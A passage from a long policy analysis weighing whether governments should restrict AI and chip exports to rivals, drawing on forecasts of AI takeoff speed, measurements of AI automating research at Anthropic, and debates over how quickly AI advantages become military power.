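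An article in Lawfare adds that a lead in military AI would not last unless the leader used it to disable its rival permanently. The leader would have to conquer the other country, destroy and then police its AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Few people who talk about winning the race seem to have such a war of domination in mind.

The best objection is that a government may need a threshold even if AI never makes a sudden jump. Suppose that selling AI to a rival brings a steady benefit of 10 a year, while the harm starts at 2 a year and grows by 1 each year. After eight years the harm equals the benefit, and from then on the government should stop selling.

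The Cipher Brief article offers a possible reply, that the rival will get similar AI anyway. It says that China's lag has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, despite the controls. This is a good reply if it is true of the abilities that matter, but it addresses whether denial works rather than whether a threshold exists. The article also recommends narrow controls against dangers such as AI-enabled cyberweapons, so it too accepts that a government should withhold some things.

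People who claim that no threshold exists would need to show that large leads in important abilities keep fading without giving the leader lasting power. Anthropic's Mythos model is a partial test. In April 2026 the company disclosed that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, which Dodge and Hochberg consider beyond the ability of any state. If no threshold exists, this advantage should shrink as defenders repair the flaws and rivals catch up. But Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first, so the episode can't show what a government could have gained by using those months of advantage to attack.

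### A distant threshold

Others accept that AI could become decisive but expect it to take decades. Narayanan's phrase "unless and until" puts him fairly close to this group, although the title of his essay with Kapoor, *AGI is not a milestone*, suggests otherwise. In the essay, they concede that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, that it might have sudden effects, and that governments need early warning of it.

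The usual objection is that AI, unlike electricity, can help people adopt and improve it. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, teach staff to use it, and help design its successor, so the slow spread of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how AI will spread. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not mean AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

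Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, gets closer to the real disagreement. Narayanan says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. Cotra asks whether better AI might learn skills where data is plentiful and transfer them to areas where it is scarce. If it can, much of the slow learning Narayanan describes would be unnecessary.

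The contrast with older technologies is easy to overstate, since machine tools cut the parts for other machine tools and engineers have long designed computers on computers. But people had to do most of the adapting, and AI could take over some of that work, though not all of it soon. A clinical trial, for example, takes years because of safety risks and regulation, however quickly AI finds the drug. Some of these limits are choices, and a government that feared losing a war might remove them.

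It would help to know how long organisations take to make full use of a new ability, and how much AI research AI can do without people. On the second question, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the test with better models, which will be necessary because a failure in 2026 is weak evidence of how agents will perform in 2028.

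Even a distant threshold does not automatically justify waiting. If controls on chipmaking machines take four years to have an effect and AI will become decisive in twenty, a government can wait sixteen years, but only if it knows the date. Otherwise it needs at least four years' warning. Recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan names as his exception, would be the event least likely to give that much warning. He and Kapoor would answer that resilience helps whether or not the warning comes. That is true of many dangers, but better software security would do little against a rival with far superior weapons.

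### Self-defeating denial

The third claim is that denial strengthens the rival by forcing it to make what it used to buy. Under the decision rule, withholding is better only when peL > (1 − p)K, where e is the share of the loss that withholding prevents. If the claim is right, e is negative, so the left side is below zero and the condition can never hold. Even someone certain that AI would be decisive would then have to oppose denial.

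The most careful evidence on China's reaction comes from *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed more than half a million science and technology articles published in over 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021, and compared them with policy documents and leaders' speeches. Two shocks pushed China towards self-reliance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and from 2018 the US government began to cut off Chinese technology companies.

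One explanation is that Chinese agencies had different priorities and disagreed about the risks of foreign technology. American restrictions made the risks obvious to all of them at once, and leaders could use that shock to bring the agencies into line. The restrictions may therefore have solved a coordination problem inside the Chinese state.

This is good evidence about what Chinese officials wanted, but it does not measure how many chips China made as a result, and it ends before the chip controls of October 2022. The Snowden shock also had nothing to do with export controls. China set up its national chip fund the year after Snowden's revelations, and supporters of controls cite the fund as proof that Beijing acted first. Both sides may be partly right, since Beijing had its own reasons to want independence and the restrictions added to them.

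*America's AI Strategy* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a quicker reaction, in which Chinese companies short of computing power concentrated on cheaper, more efficient AI and on building a strong position in open-source models. But a company that learns to do more with each chip would do even better with more chips, so the efficiency gains reduce the harm from the controls, though they are not evidence that the controls helped China.

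Tan and colleagues themselves give supporters of denial another good answer. Countries that close off their technology innovate less, because they lose contact with the best work elsewhere. China might become more independent and still fall further behind. Opponents can reply that Chinese AI has become more open in one respect, since developers around the world now build on Chinese models.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to estimate how many chips China would have made without the controls. When the United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026, the change might have provided evidence, because a fall in orders for Huawei's chips would have suggested that the earlier ban had protected Huawei. But Beijing limited the imports, so Huawei's customers could not choose freely between the two companies' chips.

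Whether a control works may also depend on when AI becomes decisive. In a hypothetical case, a control halves a rival's computing power for six years but speeds up its chip industry so much that, from the seventh year, the rival has 20% more computing power than it would have had without the control. The control works if AI becomes decisive in year four but backfires if that happens in year ten. Two officials could therefore agree completely about China's chip industry and still disagree about the control, because only one expects AI to become decisive soon.

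### Influence through sales

A government that denies other countries its AI technology may also lose the influence that comes from supplying it. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on this point: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Chip and tool makers use the same argument, and they profit when governments accept it.

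This argument draws on an older theory. As Tan and colleagues explain, liberal scholars of international relations expect trade to make conflict more expensive and to create groups inside each country that want to keep the peace. China's behaviour fitted the theory fairly well for about three decades, as it joined global research and supply networks. It then turned towards self-reliance, which the theory does not explain.

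That change points to the main weakness of the argument. A supplier has influence because it could stop supplying, but once it does, or seems likely to, the customer looks for alternatives. Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it already regards American chips as a stopgap, so more sales would probably not make it dependent again.

The argument is stronger for the rest of the world. According to the Cipher Brief article, Chinese open models are becoming the standard choice for governments in the Global South that want their own AI, and for start-ups even in the United States. This might give China a large say in technical standards, but it gives Beijing less power to coerce anyone, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing objects. American chips create more dependence, because a country that needs new ones every few years has to stay on good terms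 with the seller.

Market share alone cannot show that selling AI abroad gives the United States influence. Supporters of that argument need cases in which a government changed its policy because it relied on American AI, for example by removing Huawei's equipment or policing chip smugglers. Such cases would count against controls that also burden third countries, such as the new licence requirements of November 2026, but they would be a poor reason to sell to China, because the United States can refuse China and still supply everyone else.

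## Disagreement over how fast AI will improve

A control that weakens a rival for six years and strengthens it afterwards makes sense only if AI becomes decisive within those six years. Officials therefore need to estimate how fast AI will improve. Forecasts differ by more than twenty years, and forecasters often mean different things by "fast".

### What people mean by takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves after it reaches roughly human level at key mental tasks, above all at AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the idea, measured it by the time from human-level AI to AI far more capable than any person. He defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a slow one as taking decades or centuries.

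In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow AI takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling it in four would require growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a greater economic upheaval than the industrial revolution.

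Suppose a laboratory's AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months, but factories, hospitals and regulators need ten years to make full use of it. By Bostrom's measure, this is a moderate takeoff, close to the fast end, but by Christiano's it is probably a slow one. An official who fears cyberattacks should care more about Bostrom's measure, because hackers can use the AI before the economy changes. An official who thinks of power as industrial strength should care more about Christiano's.

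Takeoff speed is also different from the date when takeoff begins, which people in the field call a timeline. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of whether AI will soon do all the work of AI researchers from the question of whether progress would then accelerate. Someone can expect takeoff to begin in 2027 and last fifteen years, or to begin in 2045 and last one year.

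Forecasts also depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### The feedback loop

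The main reason to expect a rapid takeoff is that AI can help build better AI. Davidson describes a loop in which better AI does more of the work of AI researchers, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Research effort also includes experiments on expensive chips. Takeoff accelerates if each trip around the loop is quicker than the last, even when the supply of chips stays the same.

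Small differences in how long each improvement takes, compared with the one before, lead to very different overall speeds. Suppose AI's ability, by some measure, has to double ten times, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, all ten take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% more time, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, all ten take about 26 years.

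Diminishing returns of this kind are one possible brake. Another is work that AI cannot yet speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic's model Claude produced so much code that human review of the code became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work f times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

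times faster. With s at 80% and f at 10, the result is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could only make the job five times faster, because people would still do the other fifth at their old pace.

Chips may be the hardest constraint to overcome. A million automated researchers could propose far more experiments than a laboratory has the computing power to run, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only in very large training runs.

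Outsiders can't easily tell how tight these constraints are. In July METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implied about research. AI could have produced that rise by making coding at least 23 times faster, if extra code had little value and researchers moved on to other work. A much smaller speedup could also explain the rise if extra code was very valuable. These two explanations imply different speeds for research as a whole.

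Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly disagreed over how much faster Anthropic's staff would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the improvement it had seen. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the figure at around fivefold. AI that quadruples staff productivity has nearly doubled the pace of progress by Redwood's estimate, but barely changed it by Anthropic's.

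### Turning assumptions into a speed

Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* presented a model that made such assumptions explicit. In the model, takeoff runs from when AI can do 20% of the economy's mental tasks to when it can do all of them. Davidson measures the distance between those points in effective compute, which is the computing power used in a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Effective compute grows as companies spend more, chips improve and researchers find better methods. It grows faster as AI takes over more tasks, because AI then contributes to research on chips and algorithms.

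A much simpler version divides a distance, the increase in effective compute that AI still needs, by the speed at which effective compute grows. If the most difficult tasks need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20%, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's own contribution triples the average pace, so that each tenfold step takes four months, takeoff lasts sixteen months. Davidson's median estimate in 2023 was about three years. The distance was the weak point, because nobody had seen AI cross it and so nobody could say how long it was.

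The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a newer forecasting model that originally used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they thought this method had huge weaknesses, since nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers. They now prefer to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, subtract one, and calculate how quickly the result doubles.

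Suppose AI makes programmers three times as fast today. Subtracting one from that speed-up gives two, and suppose this figure doubles every six months. If full automation of coding corresponds to a ninefold speed-up, the figure has to reach eight, which takes a year. If it corresponds to a 33-fold speed-up, the figure has to reach 32, which takes two years. The method is more transparent than the old one, but the forecast still depends on what speed-up somebody chooses to count as full automation.

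On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it unusually deep access to internal data. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

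### Rapid, gradual and bottlenecked takeoff

The AI Futures Project took the assessment as strong support for a rapid takeoff. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the milestone would probably be reached in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. Their estimates of the chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027 ranged from 35% to 65%.

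Christiano, long associated with slow takeoff, has also changed his view. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause until alignment and security have improved.

People who expect gradual improvement think AI will make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Davidson considers this a serious possibility, and estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even without further acceleration. Many of them also expect slow adoption to delay AI's effects on economies and armies, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

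On the persistent-bottleneck view, AI may soon do all of AI research, but a shortage of some other input would still keep it from becoming superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's assessment has no bearing on whether automating AI research would lead to superhuman ability in other fields. An automated researcher can test a new training method in hours, but it may have no quick way to learn what makes a good military commander or diplomat, because data on such work is scarce and the results take years to appear.

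Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks the doubling described in the same report rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra research labour achieves little without extra chips, because labour had accelerated and compute had not. If compute for experiments had also accelerated, the doubling would not rule those theories out. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow the loop later.

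### How takeoff speed moves the threshold

Under the decision rule, a government should withhold AI when p, the probability of a decisive advantage, exceeds K / (K + eL). Takeoff speed affects p because a lead of a few months could become impossible to overcome in a rapid takeoff, while a gradual takeoff would give followers time to copy the leader. Takeoff speed also affects e, the share of the loss that withholding prevents, but it is less clear whether a faster takeoff raises or lowers it.

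The table again covers the large power with a K of 1 and an L of 9. The values of e are invented and describe a ban on selling finished chips.

| Course of takeoff | Why the ban does or doesn't work | e | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, beginning in about three years | The rival runs short of chips just when they matter | 2/3 | 14% |
| Rapid, beginning within months | The rival uses the chips it already has | 1/9 | 50% |
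| Gradual, over about fifteen years | The rival has time to build its own chip industry | 1/18 | 67% |
| Slow because chips remain scarce | Each chip withheld costs the rival a lot of progress, until its own industry catches up | 1/3 | 25% |

People who expect the supply of chips to limit AI progress usually doubt that superintelligence is close, but they also have good reason to think that a rival without chips would fall behind. Their view can therefore support denying chips to rivals. If human judgement or scarce data limits progress instead, withholding chips achieves much less.

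Takeoff speed also determines which indicator a government can wait for before acting. If a ban takes a year to have much effect and takeoff lasts six months, officials who wait for takeoff to begin will act too late. They need an earlier sign, such as the share of AI research that AI does itself. In a gradual takeoff, they could wait until AI had visibly changed some industries or weapons and still have years to respond.

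#### Short and long timelines

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics to the incoming Trump administration, argues that the value of export controls depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. If it is two or three years away, chip controls could be worthwhile, because China might copy the models but would lack the chips to run them on a large scale. If it is ten or more years away, China will probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies sales and encouraged their future competitors.

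The brief gives evidence for both sides and does not choose between them. By its account, the controls held SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to tens of thousands of advanced wafers a month instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. But SMIC still made the chips without the newest lithography machines. ICLE also describes a drawback that grows with time. China has less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it cannot buy Taiwan's best chips anyway and no longer needs them.

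Scenarios of three years and ten years leave a large gap between them, and most officials would give some weight to each. Suppose a control brings a benefit of 6 if AI becomes decisive within five years and a loss of 4 if it does not. If q is the chance that AI becomes decisive within five years, the control is worth having when 6q > 4(1 − q), or when q is above 40%. A forecaster's median date is not enough to settle this, because two people could both have a median of ten years from now while one puts q at 45% and the other at 10%. The first should vote for the control and the second against it.

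#### When faster takeoff means less denial

The risk researcher David Manheim argues that expecting a faster takeoff is not always a reason to favour denial more strongly. Policies on where companies build chip factories and power stations take most of a decade to have their effect. TSMC, for example, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and needed about five years to start production there. If takeoff comes within two or three years, companies will have to use factories that already exist or are nearly finished, and a new industrial policy will come too late to matter.

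Manheim thinks such policies would also matter little in a gradual takeoff, because the main gains would go to the countries that used AI best, wherever the chips came from. Moving chip production would therefore matter much only within a fairly narrow range of takeoff speeds.

One reply is that export controls could matter a great deal if takeoff comes at any time before about 2035, a wider range than Manheim allowed, because China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking sooner. A country with ten times as much compute could also run ten times as many AI workers, even if both countries had equally good models. Manheim accepted that these replies probably answered the objection to export controls, but not the objection to policies on where to build factories.

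His complication therefore applies best to measures that take a long time to work, such as a ban on chipmaking machines. A government that expected takeoff in 2027 would get little from such a ban. It would do better to stop shipments of finished chips, block remote access to data centres and guard model weights. If takeoff were only months away, even those steps might do little. Manheim thinks governments would then need to cooperate to keep AI under control, and a fight over hardware would make that harder.

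Someone who expects takeoff in the mid-2030s has the opposite priorities. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom ICLE quotes, would strengthen controls on chipmaking machines and drop the ones on finished chips. This would keep China buying American chips while making it harder for China to replace them. Thompson and someone who expects takeoff in 2027 could both support export controls but want the government to ban different products.

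### What the evidence of 2026 supports

#### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, meaning it a little more than tripled each year.

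In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and that the models' abilities in AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year, for METR's chart before the update.

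People who expect a rapid takeoff stress this trend, while those who expect bottlenecks can point to other results from the same update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

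An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, fits this pattern. It found that AI progress clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but mostly in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by rewarding success.

Both readings are partly right, but they address different questions. Much of AI research is programming, so AI could greatly speed it up while people still chose the research directions. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this is already happening. But a long time horizon in software is weak evidence that AI will soon match experts in fields where nobody can check the answer quickly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, which a test of software tasks cannot show.

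#### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure the feedback loop directly. In September it announced that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure had been under 1% in February.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI. To "lead" a task, AI must do most of it from general instructions while people supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

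A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like the start of a rapid takeoff. Someone who expects bottlenecks would focus instead on the share of work that is fully autonomous, which is still zero. If people have to supervise every kind of task, Amdahl's law still limits the total speed-up, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. This question will be easier to settle than most because the two sides predict different values for the share of fully autonomous work. If supervision is a lasting bottleneck, that share should stay near zero through 2027.

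Sarma and colleagues advise officials to revise any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research or can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Whether AI has already met the first condition depends on the meaning of "substantially". The share is 26% if AI must lead the work and over 90% if it only has to collaborate. AI could meet the second condition soon. If the best models could complete 20-hour tasks half the time, and that length doubled every four months, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in eight months. However, a company would not leave a model that fails half the time unsupervised for two weeks.

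#### Forecasts

Outside forecasters expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted in April and May, of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and members of the public. The survey asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming that it does happen by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

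Experts also put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, again assuming that it happens this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. An official who shared this forecast, and who thought AI would be decisive only at that level of capability, would easily reject the hypothetical control with a 40% threshold. An official who agreed with the AI Futures Project would probably put the chance by the end of 2027 above 40%, and might worry more about whether the control would work in time.

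The forecasters' recent record suggests that their dates are too late. The same survey asked for the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median forecast in each of the three groups was between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes at that reliability.

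Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were also too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

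These results are a good reason to move the survey's dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Forecasters who underestimated progress in software over 18 months may still be right about law or management in the 2040s. The survey also came before METR's November assessment, so some of the experts may have changed their minds since.

Even more reliable averages would not remove the disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts from an earlier stage of the same project and found that about half of the variation came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government with different advisers could easily end up on the other side of its threshold.

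### Why the most telling data sit inside companies

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that released models alone could support the argument that Mythos was a single jump in otherwise steady progress, but this argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Officials who rely on public tests may therefore not see an acceleration until months after it has begun, and in a rapid takeoff those would be the months when a decision mattered most.

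Companies also hold the figures that would help settle the argument over bottlenecks: how much compute goes to experiments, how much faster their researchers work, and what happens when one input grows and another does not. To test Tadepalli's suspicion about experimental compute, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic's use of compute had changed over a year or more. But the usage figures Anthropic published in September cover only one week in July, according to IT之家.

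Competition gives companies a reason to keep such details secret. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and supporters of denial should take it seriously, since Chinese laboratories could read the report too. But the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and without most of the evidence for them.

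*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that governments may be unable to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Sarma and colleagues add that no company wants to be the only one publishing such measurements, because competitors and regulators could use them against it. They suggest common standards and sharing agreements.

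In May the outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

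Such access would help governments choose indicators and learn sooner when AI had reached them. It might do less to reduce disagreement between the rapid and bottleneck camps. METR's staff, who saw the redacted evidence, report that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that they and Anthropic's own researchers remain very uncertain about what it shows overall.

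## Disagreement over how readily AI becomes military power

Analysts who agree exactly on how AI will progress can still disagree about its military convertibility, which is how readily and how soon an advantage in AI becomes an advantage in war or coercion. For example, someone who thinks conversion is slow can accept everything the AI Futures Project predicts for 2027 but expect the balance of power to have changed little by 2030.

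### From a better model to a military advantage

A developer might train a model that is unusually good at coordinating drones, but that capability would have no military value yet. Engineers would still have to connect the model to radios, sensors and weapons and test the resulting system in bad weather. Factories would have to produce the drones in large numbers, soldiers would have to train with them, and commanders would have to develop doctrine, an army's agreed way of fighting. The drones would then have to be effective against an enemy who has seen them and is trying to defeat them.

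People disagree about each of these steps. In the table, "optimist" means someone who expects AI to be converted into military power quickly, even though many of these people dread that outcome.

| Step | Optimists about conversion | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | General models will soon plan, design and hack better than people | Models that are excellent on average will still have blind spots |
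| Working system | AI can write the software that links it to existing equipment | Military records are out of date, and nobody can test a war in advance |
| Production | AI will make factories far more efficient | Materials, machinery and suppliers set the pace |
| Training and doctrine | Fear of losing will force armies to hurry | Large organisations change slowly even when they are afraid |
| Effect against an enemy | Machine speed leaves the enemy no time to respond | Enemies hide, jam, disperse and copy |

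It is tempting to conclude that a lead in AI is worth little if conversion is slow, but this does not quite follow. Suppose the leader is T months ahead in AI and needs a months to field a weapon, while its rival needs b months. The leader then has the weapon to itself for

T + b − a months.

If one country leads a rival in AI by six months and both need four years to turn it into a weapon, the leader still fields the weapon six months before the rival, but only after four years. If the rival needs just three years, perhaps because its factories are better, it fields the weapon six months before the leader.

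The value of those six months depends on the weapon. A state can use a new hacking ability at full strength immediately, because copying software costs almost nothing, but physical weapons take time to accumulate. If the leader builds 1,000 drones a month and the rival starts six months later but builds 2,000 a month, the rival catches up at the end of the first year, when each has 12,000. For physical weapons, a country's factories could easily matter more than its lead in AI, and China's large share of the world's new industrial robots might be more informative to an American official than the ranking of its models.

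### Enemies who respond

Most sceptical arguments concern the last step. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's research centre Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that AGI would give its first owner real military advantages, but smaller ones than people expect, because opponents would respond.

AGI could help an army make better decisions. But armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving its enemies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. Weisiger argues that AGI might have identified Germany's best gamble but could not have guaranteed its success.

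AGI could also help an army act faster. In Ukraine, however, each side has countered the other's drones with jammers and nets, and firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long near the front. An army that relied on AI would constantly have to replace its equipment, so the speed of resupply would limit what AI could achieve. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and backward ones. It would give a smaller advantage over an advanced army that lacked only AGI.

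This argument is convincing about easy victories over strong opponents. But a government may worry about a narrower contest, such as a war over Taiwan, in which a modest advantage in the first week could decide the outcome. The political scientist James Fearon, one of the sceptics in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND, concedes part of this. He writes that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that the result might depend on whether the defender had time to adjust.

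Fearon's main doubts are about the steps between an idea and a usable weapon. Even if AGI had brilliant ideas about drone swarms, people would have to make thousands of small decisions to turn them into factories and production processes, and thousands more to turn them into something soldiers could use. These people want different things and keep information to themselves, and more intelligence would not remove these conflicts. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, which he thinks depends more on government and society than on the AI. He also doubts that AI could free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

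Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He grants that slow procurement, risk aversion and a preference for human control may delay military use. But he expects competition to make delay intolerable, because no state will want to be much more cautious than its rivals. He warns that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, as regularly happens in the private sector.

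That comparison works best for software. A company can switch to a better model in an afternoon, much faster than a navy can replace its ships. Brundage expressly takes no position on robotics, so his forecast has little bearing on the production step on which Fearon relies most. He did expect AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025, and he was only a few months early, judging by what Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 about its Mythos model's abilities.

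Two other essays in the collection suggest that beliefs about conversion can be dangerous even when they are wrong. According to the editors' introduction, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, so a state might attack because it feared a weapon that was technically impossible. Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows what rivals have, so a fast but visible race might be safer than a slow, secret one. Kreps assumes that rivals could follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of training runs. But those measure capability, the first step, and rivals would learn little from them about how far an army had got with the other four.

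### Capability thresholds and deterrence

The sceptics mostly think of AI as a modest improvement to existing forces. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), looks for points at which a small gain in capability would change what one state can threaten another with. It draws on interviews with senior American national security figures and does not predict when any such point will come.

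The paper's main example is submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter attack because they are so hard to find. In its scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that speed would produce a century of progress, so by 2040 scientists would know what they would otherwise have learned by about 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the United States is building would not yet have made its first deployment in 2040, and it is due to retire some fifty years before 2130.

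The result depends heavily on the factor of ten. If AI only doubled the pace, scientists in 2040 would know what they would otherwise have learned by 2050, which is well within the submarines' planned lives. METR estimated a doubling for AI research at Anthropic, where AI probably helps more than it would in oceanography. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. They point to AI-assisted searches for materials that could make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical, but report no confirmed breakthrough.

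The example also covers only scientific knowledge. Someone would still have to build the detectors, spread them across an ocean and keep them working. The other side could move its submarines or use the same science to make them harder to detect. A tenfold speed-up in science would be alarming, but it would not by itself make submarines easy to find.

The paper's other example of a threshold is a planning trap, a plan that looks attractive for several moves and turns out badly later. Suppose an enemy's retreat looks like an opportunity for four moves and becomes an encirclement on the fifth. A commander who can reliably see only four moves ahead will advance, but one who can see five will not. A smooth improvement in planning ability can therefore produce an abrupt change in decisions, which is a good answer to the argument that AI cannot have a threshold because it develops continuously.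 Weisiger and Fearon would reply that war is less predictable than chess. If nobody knows where the enemy's reserves are, more computing power may not help a commander see a fifth move ahead.

Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI that improves gently as developers put more resources into it from AI that improves abruptly. They place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields such as cybersecurity, between the two. A weaker state has little reason to attack a rival whose AI is improving gently, since it loses little by waiting. It has more reason to attack if the rival seems close to an abrupt and decisive gain.

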